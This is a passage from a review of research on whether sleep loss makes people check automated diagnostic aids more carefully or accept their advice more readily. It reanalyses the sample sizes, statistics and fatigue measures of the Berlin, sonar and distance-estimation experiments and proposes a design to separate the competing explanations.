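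Chance may be the whole explanation, but the formula for the weight of advice could also contribute, because it ignores whether people move toward the advice or away from it. A student who guesses 400 km, sees an estimate of 500 km and changes the answer to 350 km has moved away from the advice, but still scores 0.5. If tired people's second guesses varied more at random, their scores would rise even if they relied on the adviser no more than rested people did. The distortion would be largest when the real weight is low, as with the mediocre adviser, for whom the increase was clearest.

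Häusser and colleagues do not report how often each group moved away from the advice. Erratic guessing cannot easily explain the results with the good adviser, because it would not have brought the sleep-deprived students level with the rested ones. It is therefore fairly certain that sleep loss increased reliance, but less certain by how much it did so with the mediocre adviser.

### Why this may not apply to automated aids

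The students had no map or timetable to check the advice against, so a tired student who doubted a first guess could compensate only by moving towards the adviser's. In the Berlin simulation, a tired student who doubted their own judgement could check the tank levels and valve flows with a click. Students trying to guard against their own tiredness could therefore rely more on advice in the first case and check more in the second, so the two results need not conflict.

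The students also knew how good each adviser was. Operators in the fault simulations had been warned that the aid could err, but otherwise had only their own experience to judge it by, which in Berlin was a long run of correct diagnoses. The clearest effect in the distance experiment involved an adviser the students knew to be mediocre, so it is weak evidence of how a tired person treats an adviser who has never yet been wrong.

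Advice from a person may also carry social pressure. Häusser and colleagues expect a stronger effect when the adviser is in the room, because ignoring the advice could seem insulting, and when the advice is an explicit recommendation. An aid's diagnosis is more directive than a distant stranger's guess, which by their reasoning should increase reliance, but rejecting it would not insult anyone.

Finally, a student estimating a distance can move a third of the way towards the advice, but an operator deciding between repairing a valve and replacing a sensor has to choose one. A weight of 0.34 therefore does not translate into any particular rate of commission errors. A higher weight is also often an improvement in a task where most people use advice too little.

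### The lack of direct evidence

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to show that sleep-deprived people follow an automated or AI aid more often than rested people. The indirect case for greater reliance on automation rests on the distance experiment, Hockey's idea that tired people switch to less effortful strategies, and a few studies of related questions. The sonar experiment by Smith and colleagues gave no sign that misuse rose, and the registry entry for the Boston trial by Brigham and Women's Hospital gives no results.

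Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, had 131 people supervise several simulated uninhabited aircraft for two hours, with an aid of either high or low reliability. Participants felt less engaged and relied on the aid less as time went on, though the drop in reliance was smaller when the aid was reliable. This is evidence against the idea that any kind of fatigue makes people accept whatever a computer recommends. It doesn't show how sleep loss affects reliance, because the fatigue came from two hours of monotonous work, and Matthews, in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, treats such task-induced fatigue as distinct from the effects of sleep loss and the body clock. The participants also saw more of the aid's errors as the session continued, so they may have relied on it less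 because they had learned how often it was wrong. And someone who accepts fewer recommendations may be checking them more carefully or merely ignoring them.

The only finding that directly links short sleep to greater trust in a machine comes from a survey. In *HRI in the AGH Space Systems planetary rover team*, Bażela and Graczak (2023) questioned members of a Polish student team about Kalman, the Mars rover they had built. Students who had slept less the night before trusted the rover more. The paper calls the correlation moderate, while the university's news article, *Do we trust robots?* (AGH UST), calls it weak.

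Bażela and Graczak did not control anyone's sleep, and they ran their survey shortly before an international contest, after weeks of intensive preparation. The members who cared most about the rover may have both worked latest and trusted it most. Sleep was also the only factor measured that correlated with trust, and with several factors tested, one may correlate by chance. Even if the link is real, it involves trust rather than use, and trust in the sonar cue moved in the opposite direction.

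According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias. If sleep loss makes people use such shortcuts more, it should also make them more likely to accept an aid's answer without checking it.

There is some evidence that sleep-deprived people rely more on mental shortcuts. In *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue in the perception of task difficulty and use of heuristics*, sleep-deprived participants rated an unattractive refrigerator lower in quality than rested participants did, and were less likely to buy it. Participants who reported more fatigue also gave an attractive refrigerator higher ratings. They seem to have judged quality more by appearance, which takes less thought than weighing other information.

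The second step is harder to make, because accepting advice is not always the easiest shortcut. The refrigerator paper cites an earlier study in which people under heavy mental load relied on appearance over advice, judging unattractive products to be poor even though other consumers had reviewed them very favourably. Whether a tired operator would follow appearance or advice probably depends on the screen. If an aid's diagnosis is large and central and the readings are in other menus, accepting the diagnosis is the shortcut. But if a gauge in the red zone is the most striking thing on the display, the operator may react to that and overlook the aid.

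Automation could also make tired people sleepier, whether or not it affects their trust. According to NASA, a study by its Fatigue Countermeasures Lab found that supervising a partially automated car can make drivers more susceptible to sleepiness, especially if they are already short of sleep. This raises a concern about monitoring, since a drowsy driver may fail to take over in time. The study adds little on whether people follow wrong advice, because the car gives no diagnosis or recommendation for the driver to accept or question.

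Recent experiments that did not involve sleep deprivation have found that people rely heavily on wrong answers from AI assistants. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports experiments in which people solved puzzles with an assistant that sometimes gave faulty advice. In one, with 485 participants, a 30-second limit for each puzzle generally lowered accuracy, and participants still relied strongly on the assistant. In another, with 450 participants, half received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. This raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%.

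If a small payment and prompt feedback can double how often people reject bad advice, then a night awake might increase reliance on an AI aid by making people less willing to put effort into getting the answer right. But participants received the bonus and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of motivation from the effect of learning that the assistant made mistakes.

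## Explanations for caution and for greater reliance

After a night awake, students in Berlin checked an aid's diagnoses carefully, while students estimating distances shifted their estimates further towards an adviser's answer. Several explanations could account for one result or the other, but none explains every result, and most of the evidence for them comes from experiments without an automated aid.

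### Compensating for a known impairment

The Berlin team's own explanation is that sleepy operators know they are more likely to make mistakes, and check more to make up for it. This requires operators to notice that sleep loss has impaired them and then act on it.

Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, examined whether people notice the effect of sleep loss on their own performance. Half of their 182 healthy volunteers spent a night awake. The next day everyone took five short smartphone tests of attention, mental arithmetic, memory and self-control three times, and rated their own performance from 1 to 9 after each test. Among rested people, 68% of the ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 51% among those who had stayed awake. People evidently think they are performing worse after a night without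 sleep.

Both the sleep-deprived and the rested volunteers were poor at judging how well they had done. Sundelin and colleagues counted a rating as accurate if it fell on the same side of the median as the person's actual score, so guessing would be right about half the time. The rested group was right 59% of the time and the sleep-deprived group 55%. The probability that sleep loss changed accuracy by more than ten percentage points was below 1%. However, both groups were so close to guessing that sleep loss had little room to reduce accuracy.

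The low ratings may not have come from noticing mistakes. On a test of remembering positions in a grid, the median score was 80% in both groups at every session, but 63% of the rested group's ratings were at or above the median, compared with 45% of the sleepless group's. Sundelin and colleagues suggest that the tests may have felt harder after a night awake, or that participants assumed sleep loss had harmed their performance. They also cite a study in which nurses on a night shift were pessimistic about their reaction times, which had not become much worse.

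General pessimism is enough to motivate checking, because an operator who feels below par can look at every reading without knowing which diagnosis is wrong. The nurses' pessimism suggests that the same motive could lead someone to check at 5 a.m. even if they have not been awake for long.

Recognizing a particular mistake is harder, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring*, Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues (2021) found 28 studies of whether people can monitor their performance and errors after sleep loss, but only 11 were suitable for meta-analysis. Sundelin and colleagues, who cite this review, describe the field's findings as conflicting. Some studies found that sleep loss made people overconfident, while others found underconfidence, better accuracy or no effect.

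The kind of sleep loss may matter. In a thesis, Boardman (2022) found that people were less aware of their errors after restricted sleep, but not after total sleep deprivation. Someone who has been up all night may therefore be more careful than someone who has had a week of short nights, even if both make as many mistakes. Total sleep loss can still impair error detection, however. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a review of brain recordings, reports that the brain's electrical response to an error is often weaker in sleep-deprived people.

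Awareness of impairment does not seem to be enough to make operators check more. The sonar operators were sleepiest before their last session, yet they finished that session faster than any other. In Sauer's life-support experiment, participants knew they were tired and still looked at the cabin readings less often.

Awareness of tiredness also doesn't determine how people respond to it. Häusser and colleagues start from the same premise as the Berlin team, citing studies in which people's confidence fell along with their performance, but they reason that taking advice could help people compensate. The same self-doubt could therefore lead one person to check the aid and another to accept its answer, so something else must determine which happens.

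### A smaller appetite for risk

An operator who accepts a diagnosis without checking it takes the risk that the aid is wrong. If sleep loss makes people less willing to take risks, sleep-deprived operators would probably check more. The Berlin team cited two studies to support this idea.

In *Effects of sleep deprivation and morningness-eveningness traits on risk-taking*, Killgore (2007) tested 54 healthy adults when they were rested, after 23 hours awake, and again after recovery sleep. They played a computer game in which each pump of a balloon added to their winnings but made the balloon more likely to burst, which would wipe out the winnings from that balloon. After the night awake, the volunteers took fewer risks in the game and described themselves as less inclined to take risks. Their willingness to take risks returned after they slept, so practice is unlikely to explain the drop.

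The other study used a questionnaire to measure attitudes to risk in 24 people who stayed awake for up to 36 hours. Their willingness to take risks fell during the night. The next day it stayed low in people who had just spent a week in confinement, but rose again in those who had not. At least part of the change therefore seems to follow the body clock.

A more tightly controlled experiment gives less support to this explanation. Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, had 13 people play the balloon game every two hours during 39 hours awake, lying in bed in dim light. The only reliable sign of greater caution came after 29.5 hours, whereas the Berlin students had been awake for 20 to 24 hours during their night session. With 13 people playing for imaginary money, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller,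 earlier change, but it provides no evidence of one.

People seem to take more risks after longer periods awake. Killgore, Balkin and Wesensten (2006), in *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation*, gave 34 people the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks. When rested, the participants quickly learned to avoid the risky decks, which offer large gains but lose money in the long run. After 49.5 hours awake, they chose those decks more and more often as the game went on.

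The players may have chosen badly because they could not keep track of which deck caused the losses, rather than because they had developed a taste for risk. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* (Whitney, Kurinec and Hinson, 2023) classes the game among tasks that require a player to connect each choice with its outcome, which sleep loss impairs. But bad memory is a less convincing explanation for the balloon game, where the risk is always in view. *Caffeine protects against increased risk-taking propensity during severe sleep deprivation* (Killgore, Kamimori and Balkin, 2011) also reports increased risk-taking, measured with that game and a questionnaire.

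The wider literature tends to link sleep loss to riskier choices. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) included 25 studies, of which nine found that sleep loss led to riskier decisions and six found no significant effect on decision-making. An earlier review, cited in *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage*, linked sleep deprivation to riskier decisions in 25 of 32 studies. These counts combine very different tasks and amounts of sleep loss, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a single night awake.

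Even after one night, whether sleep loss makes people more or less cautious may depend on their sex and on whether they stand to gain or lose. Lim, Boardman and colleagues (2022), in *Sex moderates the effects of total sleep deprivation and sleep restriction*, had 47 adults choose between pairs of gambles for real money. Sleep loss made women more cautious when the gambles involved possible gains, and a night awake made men take more risks when they involved possible losses. Neither sex changed on the other kind of gamble. Checking a diagnosis is mostly a way to avoid a loss, so if these results carried over to it, sleep-deprived men would check less and sleep-deprived women would check as much as usual.

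Lower risk-taking also fits poorly with Sauer's experiment, in which tired participants seemed to adopt a riskier way of monitoring.

### Checking as a way to stay awake

The Berlin team also suggested that sleepy operators check more to stay involved in the job and keep themselves awake. If so, the extra checking should appear mainly when they have little else to do.

The Berlin students had time to spare. At night, they spent only about eight minutes of a typical 40-minute block with the aid dealing with faults. For the rest of the time they watched the system and did their secondary tasks.

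There is some evidence that making decisions keeps a tired person more alert than waiting does. Ruiz-Herrera and colleagues gave volunteers both the PVT and the balloon game. Reactions on the PVT were slower in every session from 19.5 hours awake onwards, but decisions in the balloon game were reliably slower only between 23.5 and 29.5 hours. The researchers suggest that weighing a choice may partly compensate for failing attention, though the balloon game could also just be a less sensitive measure of sleepiness.

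The small amount of extra checking in Berlin is a problem for this explanation. The students viewed perhaps two or three more of the needed readings in two hours, too few to keep anyone awake. They may also have opened readings they did not need, but the published measure leaves those out. They also rated their workload higher at night than by day, which suggests they were not looking for something to do, although staying awake can itself be hard work.

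If operators check the system to stay awake, they should do so mostly between alarms, when the job is dullest. The students tested at 5 a.m. looked at the system more often during those periods, but Sauer's participants looked less often after a night awake. This explanation fits both results only if exhausted people lack the energy to check.

### Slower learning from the aid's mistakes

Sleep loss could also increase reliance on an aid by making people slower to learn from its mistakes. Psychologist Paul Whitney and colleagues studied this kind of learning in *Feedback Blunting* (2015). They kept 13 people awake for 62 hours and compared them with 13 rested people. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to respond to each or hold back. They won or lost imaginary money depending on whether they were right, and had to use these results to work out which numbers called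 for a response.

The experimenters then reversed the rule without warning. In the university news article *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, Ferguson reports that rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while sleep-deprived people had almost no success even after 40. The sleep-deprived people also had a weaker sweat response, a sign of emotional arousal, to the results of their choices. They had more lapses of attention, but these did not explain their failure to adapt. Whitney and colleagues concluded that a sleep-deprived person may register an error without the error having its usual effect on what they do next.

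Sixty-two hours is far longer than a night shift, but other experiments found similar problems after shorter periods of sleep deprivation. In one with 19 people, the sleep-deprived group had trouble adapting to a reversed rule after 30.5 hours awake. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people processed negative feedback less well after eight hours of deprivation.

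Whitney and colleagues later linked such problems to memory. They describe an experiment in which people heard words spoken by a man or a woman. Even when sleep-deprived people recognized a word, they were worse at remembering who had said it. An operator with this difficulty might remember that a repair had failed but not connect the failure with the aid's diagnosis.

Rested operators learn from an aid's mistakes. In one of the Berlin team's daytime experiments, students who had seen a single wrong diagnosis checked more thoroughly than others over the next 20 faults. If feedback has less effect on tired operators, they should increase their checking less after the aid makes a mistake and be more likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis.

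The experiments with fault-diagnosing aids could not test this, because each person saw the aid fail only once and then worked without it. A single failure can show whether a tired person catches a mistake, but researchers can see what the person learned from it only if the aid continues to give advice.

Weaker learning from feedback might explain why the Berlin students checked carefully at night even before the aid had made any mistakes, because correct diagnoses are feedback too. An operator who sees a long run of them learns that checking is a waste of time, and the sleep-deprived people in *Feedback Blunting* were also slow to learn the original rule. Tired operators might therefore become complacent more slowly. This would fit the reconstruction of the Berlin averages, in which only rested students who already knew the aid checked noticeably less. If this speculation is right, the same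 impairment could make people safer before an aid's first mistake and less safe after it.

The sonar experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation because the exhausted operators did not keep a fixed good opinion of the aid. Their trust in the cue fell over the night, as it would if they were learning about its faults, though the fall may have had another cause.

### The cost of checking

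Whether people check an aid or accept its answer may depend on how much work checking takes. On this hypothesis, tired people doubt themselves and look for the easiest way to avoid a mistake. They check the evidence when it is easy to reach, skip it when checking is slow or laborious, and rely more on the advice when there is nothing to check.

A simple rule shows how tiredness could have opposite effects on cheap and expensive checks. A check is worth making when

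p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the aid is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, L is the loss from acting on a wrong diagnosis, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose that the aid is wrong once in 50 times, that checking always reveals a mistake, and that a wrong repair causes 300 seconds of extra work. Checking then saves an average of six seconds per diagnosis. A rested operator gains four seconds from a check that takes two seconds, and one second from a check that takes five.

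Now suppose that a night awake doubles the loss, because a tired person finds it harder to control the system by hand, and makes each second of checking feel like three. The average saving rises to 12 seconds. The two-second check now feels like six seconds of work, so its net benefit rises from four seconds to six. The five-second check feels like 15 seconds of work and is no longer worth making. These numbers are invented, but they show how a tired operator could have more reason to make easy checks and less reason to make hard ones.

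Some independent evidence suggests that sleep loss makes effort seem more burdensome. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* cites experiments in which sleep loss affected how people discount rewards that take effort to obtain, and others in which it made people rely more on mental shortcuts. Tiredness could also reduce d, if people look at a reading without taking it in, and that would weaken the case for every kind of check.

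The hypothesis fits the main pattern. Checking was easy in Berlin, but it was impossible in the distance experiment, and students there relied more on the adviser. Sauer's participants had to keep watching the readings without an alarm to prompt them, which takes a lot of effort, and they did it less. The sonar operators had to examine each circled object closely, and their results show no clear change in either direction.

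A hypothesis is easy to fit to results that are already known, and these experiments differ in many ways besides the effort of checking the aid. No published sleep experiment appears to have varied that effort while keeping everything else the same.

Two findings also count against the hypothesis. In Sauer's thesis, tired participants identified fewer faults when they had open access to the readings, and information therefore took the least effort to get, but not when the computer restricted access. If people were weighing effort against benefit, the Berlin students with the full-repair aid should have checked less than those with the diagnosis-only aid, but there was no reliable difference.

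### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could test all five explanations if it varied sleep, the effort needed for checking, the workload and the penalty for mistakes. Volunteers would train in fault diagnosis as thoroughly as the Berlin students did, then spend a night either awake or asleep. Everyone would start work at eight in the morning, so both groups would be tested at the same time of day.

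At each fault, operators would see the readings for two seconds, choose a provisional diagnosis and rate their confidence in it. They would then see the aid's diagnosis and decide whether to check it. (Asking for a provisional diagnosis might make people more careful, but it would do so in both groups.) From one block to the next, the experimenters would change how operators could check:

- They could open each reading with one click.
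- They could open each reading only after waiting 20 seconds.
- They could not open any readings, and had to choose between their own diagnosis and the aid's.

Each person would do all three kinds of block once with few secondary tasks and once with many, in an order that varied between people. They would lose a small amount of money for a wrong repair of some faults and a large amount for others, and the screen would show the amount.

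The aid would be right throughout these blocks, so that a mistake could not affect how people checked in later blocks. It would then give a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters would tell the operator about the error. Another 20 faults would follow, with one-click checking and few secondary tasks, and the aid would be wrong about two of them. The operator's response to these faults would show what they had learned from the aid's first mistake.

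| Explanation | Expected effect of a night awake |
|---|---|
| People compensate for a known impairment | More checking by those who have lost most confidence in their own diagnoses, whatever the workload or penalty |
| People become less willing to take risks | More checking, mainly when the penalty is large |
| People check in order to stay awake | More checking when there are few secondary tasks, including of irrelevant readings, but not when there are many |
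| People learn less from feedback | A smaller increase in checking after the aid's first mistake, and more acceptance of its later ones |
| The cost of checking decides | More checking when it takes one click, less when it takes 20 seconds, and more switching to the aid's diagnosis when the readings are locked |

Several of these effects could appear together. An operator might check more because of self-doubt and still learn little from the aid's first mistake. The most informative result would be a reversal, in which the same tired people checked more than rested people when checking took one click and less when it took 20 seconds. Only the explanation based on the time and effort of checking clearly predicts that. If tired people checked less when they had to wait but did not switch to the aid's diagnosis more often when the readings were locked, the time and effort of checking would matter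 but would not explain why sleepless students relied more on an adviser.

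## What the samples and the fatigue measures can support

Most of these explanations are meant to account for the Berlin result, in which seven of 16 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis by day and only one of 16 followed it after a night awake. That contrast is based on eight errors and would look much weaker if one student had acted differently. It is also hard to say how impaired the students were that night, because they felt sleepy but their reactions had barely slowed.

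### Eight errors among 32 students

Fisher's exact test suits counts this small. It gives the probability that chance alone would divide eight errors so unevenly between two groups of 16. There are 10,518,300 ways to pick eight students out of 32. The number of ways in which seven or all eight come from the day group is

(11,440 × 16) + 12,870 = 195,910

Here 11,440 is the number of ways to pick seven students from the day group, 16 is the number of ways to pick the eighth from the night group, and 12,870 is the number of ways to pick all eight from the day group. A two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction. This doubles the total to 391,820, so p = 391,820 ÷ 10,518,300, or about 0.037.

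By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. One student more or less would have moved this result across the line:

| Errors by day (of 16) | Errors at night (of 16) | p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.113 |

The Berlin team reported a p below 0.02, but they used analysis of variance, which is meant for measured quantities, not yes-or-no answers. A chi-squared test gives a p of 0.014, which stays just below 0.05 after either change in the table. However, the chi-squared test is an approximation, and statisticians usually advise against it when chance would give fewer than five errors per group. Here chance would give four. Fisher's test tends to give p-values that are too high, so the true value may lie between the two results.

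The size of the effect is even less certain. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval for a percentage from a small sample:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula p is the share of students who erred, n is 16 and z is 1.96. The interval is about 23% to 67% for the day group and 1% to 28% for the night group. Combining the two gives an interval of roughly 7 to 61 percentage points for the difference. A night awake might therefore have prevented most commission errors or only a few.

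The result also depends on the comparison group. One tired student erred, as did three of the 22 rested students in the long run of the team's second daytime experiment. Fisher's test comparing these two groups gives a p of 0.62, which is no sign of a difference.

### How many people it would take

Suppose that a night awake really reduces the error rate from 44% to 20%, which would be an important effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need roughly this many people in each group:

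(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.44 − 0.20)² ≈ 55

The 1.96 sets the significance level, and the 0.84 sets the power, or chance of detection, at 80%. Fisher's test would need closer to 65 people in each group. An experiment with 16 in each group would have at best a one-in-three chance of detecting the same effect.

Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With two groups of 16, Fisher's test cannot give a p below 0.05 unless the groups' counts differ by at least five people, or 31 percentage points. A true difference of 24 points could reach significance only if chance inflated the observed difference. If sleep loss does reduce commission errors, a larger experiment would probably find a smaller reduction than the Berlin experiment did.

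Sleep researchers often need few participants because sleep loss affects vigilance so strongly. Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss*, calculate that eight people, each tested rested and then during 23 hours awake, are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in lapses. A sample large enough to detect this effect can still be far too small to show how tiredness changes people's use of a decision aid.

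### One failure, one answer

Each Berlin student received only one wrong diagnosis, so the experiment produced just 32 yes-or-no results on errors. Its estimate of checking was much steadier because the researchers could measure checking at 18 faults in each session.

Showing every student several wrong diagnoses would produce more answers, but people check more after a first failure, so the later answers would come from warier students.

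Repeated failures also add less information than their number suggests, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If r is the correlation between a person's answers, the number of independent answers is about

people × failures ÷ [1 + (failures − 1) × r]

If 16 people each face four failures and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.5, their 64 answers provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. The sonar experiment did present many wrong cues to each person, so it measured how tired people use an aid they already know to be fallible rather than how they respond to its first mistake.

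The next table gives estimates of the smallest effect each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. Most of the figures come from the published test statistics and confidence intervals. The sonar figure also depends on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between each person's results in different sessions.

| Measure | People | Effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, following the wrong diagnosis | 16 by day, 16 at night | A fall from 44% to about 5% |
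| Berlin, needed readings viewed | 32, tested twice | A change of about 7 percentage points |
| 5 a.m. experiment, early and afternoon groups | About 24 in each | A difference of 0.8 standard deviations |
| Sonar experiment, correct cues rejected | 36, tested repeatedly | A change of about 12 percentage points |
| Distance experiment, weight given to the mediocre adviser | 46 sleepless, 50 rested | A difference of about 0.09 |
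| Distance experiment, weight given to the good adviser | 46 sleepless, 50 rested | A difference of about 0.11 |

The Berlin experiment could not reliably detect a change in errors much smaller than the one it found. The 5 a.m. experiment found no reliable difference in accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the groups were equally accurate, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The share of correct cues that the sonar operators rejected could have risen from 20% to 30% without the experiment detecting it. The distance experiment was more sensitive, but the observed increase of 0.06 for the good adviser was still smaller than it could reliably detect.

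### Little room for more checking

Since the Berlin students already viewed 92% of the needed readings by day, their checking could rise by at most eight percentage points. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about seven points, so it could have missed most of the possible increases.

The rise to 97% was barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.046). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 9.9 points, which extends beyond the largest possible rise. Ordinary statistical methods assume that scores can vary freely in both directions, and they work badly when many people are close to a perfect score, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

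Time spent checking has no such ceiling. Students took 3.1 seconds longer at night, with a confidence interval of about 0.6 to 5.6 seconds and a p-value of about 0.017. The differences in time, readings and errors were all in the direction of greater care. Researchers who test three outcomes sometimes divide the 0.05 threshold by three, giving 0.017, to allow for the extra chance of a false positive. Under that threshold, the result for time would be borderline and the other two would not be significant. The correction is strict for three measures of the same behaviour that agree with each other, but none of the three results is strong enough to be conclusive alone.

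### How tired were they?

The experiments used three kinds of fatigue measure: people's own ratings, reaction times and a computer model's estimate.

| Experiment and measure | Rested | After a night awake |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, Stanford Sleepiness Scale (1–7) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Berlin, average PVT reaction | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Berlin, slowest tenth of PVT reactions | 417 ms | 446 ms |
| Sonar, Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (1–9) | 4.00 | 8.05 |
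| Sonar, modelled alertness (0–100) | 83 | 58 |

On the Stanford scale, 1 means active and wide awake, and 7 means close to sleep and no longer fighting it. On the Karolinska scale, 4 means "fairly alert" and 8 means sleepy, with some effort to stay alert. The sonar operators' ratings moved half the length of their scale, and the Berlin students' ratings moved a little over a third of theirs. Because the scales use different wording, the larger shift does not establish that the operators were sleepier.

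Both scales measure how people feel. If people check more because they know they are tired, a rating may predict checking better than a reaction-time test. But ratings are a poor guide to actual impairment. In *Alteration of Brain Gray Matter Density After 24 h of Sleep Deprivation*, volunteers' sleepiness ratings rose from 3.6 to 7.4 and their PVT scores got worse, but the people who felt the largest change were not the ones whose scores worsened most.

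People can also give careless ratings. Smith and colleagues collected a sleepiness rating before and after every sonar session, and all but three of the later ratings matched the earlier ones. They concluded that the task had not made people sleepier. But the sessions lasted more than an hour on average, some of them in the middle of the night, so such close agreement on a nine-point scale is hard to believe. Many participants may have repeated their previous answer. The Berlin students, by contrast, rated themselves sleepier as the night went on.

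### Sixteen milliseconds

The Berlin students' average reaction slowed by only 16 milliseconds, which makes them look barely impaired, but average reaction time is a poor way to score the PVT because one long lapse can dominate it. Suppose someone responds in 250 milliseconds three times, then drifts off and takes five seconds. The average reaction is 1,438 milliseconds, nearly six times as long as before the lapse. If the experimenters first convert each reaction to a speed (responses per second), the lapse has less effect, and the average falls from 4 to 3.05, a drop of 24%.

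Basner and Dinges compared ten ways of scoring the test in 31 people who stayed awake for 33 hours. For each score, they divided the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. This effect size was 1.93 for speed and 1.86 for the number of lapses, but only 0.64 for average reaction time, largely because two people had slowed by more than two seconds. They recommend speed and lapses as the main scores and advise against average reaction time. The Berlin team reported neither speed nor lapses.

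The same calculation for the Berlin students' average reaction time gives an effect size of about 0.75. The slowing was therefore small but consistent from person to person, and at least as detectable as in the longer experiment. The students seem to have had few long lapses, because even the slowest tenth of their reactions averaged less than the half second that counts as a lapse.

Other laboratories have found somewhat more slowing. Typical reaction time rose by 43 milliseconds in the brain-scan experiment above and by 30 milliseconds in *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, where the number of lapses did not change. *A resting-state EEG dataset for sleep deprivation* reports more lapses but no change in median reaction time. With samples of this size, a single PVT score is a rough measure of how impaired a group was.

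The timing of the test matters more than the choice of score. The Berlin students took the PVT before starting work at 4 a.m., about three hours before the aid gave its wrong diagnosis. Their impairment was probably still growing, because in Basner and Dinges's experiment, where people had also got up at 8 a.m. the previous day, it peaked at 9 or 11 a.m., after 25 to 27 hours awake. The Berlin students felt sleepy and had slowed slightly when they started work, but nobody measured their reactions at the time of the wrong diagnosis.

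### An estimate from wrist movement

The sonar experiment estimated the operators' fatigue with a model and did not test their reaction times. The operators wore a wristband that recorded movement, and software used the recording to work out when they had slept. The model, SAFTE, combined their recent sleep, hours awake, body-clock time and light exposure into an alertness score from 0 to 100. A score below 70 indicates a high risk of errors from fatigue, and the operators averaged 69 before the midnight session and 58 before the last one.

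These scores predict how impaired a typical person would be after the same sleep and waking hours; they don't measure the wearer's own performance. The model leaves little room for individual differences. Average alertness fell by 28.7 points between 6 p.m. and the following morning, and Smith and colleagues report a standardized effect of about 30. Dividing the drop by the effect size implies that the drop varied between people by only about one point. Real performance tests don't produce effects that large; the most sensitive PVT score in Basner and Dinges's comparison had an effect size of 1.94.

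The model's score is good evidence that the operators had stayed awake into hours when most people perform badly, but it cannot show that these operators did. Their hit rate did not fall, and nobody searched without the cue at night, so the experiment provides no independent evidence of how impaired they were.

### Some people cope much better than others

People differ greatly in how much a sleepless night affects them, and the differences last. In *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures*, volunteers twice stayed awake for at least 26 hours. Consistent differences between people accounted for about 79% of the variation in PVT lapses and 58% of the variation in self-rated sleepiness. *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss* found similar stability over months and years. Performance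 tests agreed with each other, as did people's self-ratings, but the ratings did not identify the worst performers.

In *Dealing with Inter-Individual Differences in the Temporal Dynamics of Fatigue and Performance*, Van Dongen, Maislin and Dinges (2004) called for researchers to include differences between individuals in models of fatigue, many of which ignored them at the time. An experimenter can also measure vulnerability to sleep loss directly. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* used five PVT sessions, from 16 to 24 hours after waking, to sort 160 people into groups by how badly sleep loss affected them.

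Differences in vulnerability to sleep loss matter most when an experiment compares separate groups. If a third of people are especially vulnerable, a random group of 16 should contain five or six of them, but it will often contain as few as three or as many as eight by chance. The 16 Berlin students who received the wrong diagnosis at night could have been unusually resilient. Comparing the same 32 students by day and at night avoids this problem for checking, but not for errors, because each student received only one wrong diagnosis.

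Individual differences could also leave average checking almost unchanged, if mildly affected people check more and badly affected people check less. The Berlin team could have looked for this by comparing each student's slowing on the PVT with the change in that student's checking. With 32 students, though, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was fairly strong, about 0.48 or more.

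In the sonar experiment, Smith and colleagues had to exclude five people who might have slept. If any of them did, the remaining operators were better at resisting sleep than the original group.

### How long the task lasts

Tired people can often perform well for a few minutes, so a short test may miss the effects of sleep loss. In *The Impact of Task Length on Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) Performance*, Caldwell, Ramspott and Gardner (1998) gave 30-minute runs of the multi-task test to pilots and flight students who went without sleep for about 38 hours. They analysed data from 17 men and divided each run into three ten-minute parts.

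The harm from sleep loss grew clearer as a run went on, especially in tracking and in responses to radio messages and gauges. For missed warning lights, the sessions differed only in the last ten minutes, and only marginally (p = 0.055). Caldwell and colleagues conclude that a test needs at least 30 minutes of continuous work before its results can begin to generalize to a real job.

The students in the 5 a.m. experiment used the same test in ten-minute runs. Their performance showed no decline on three of the four jobs, but longer runs might have revealed some. The tasks with a decision aid lasted longer, so they were better suited to detecting a decline. The Berlin students had been working for more than two and a half hours when the aid failed, and the average sonar session lasted over an hour.

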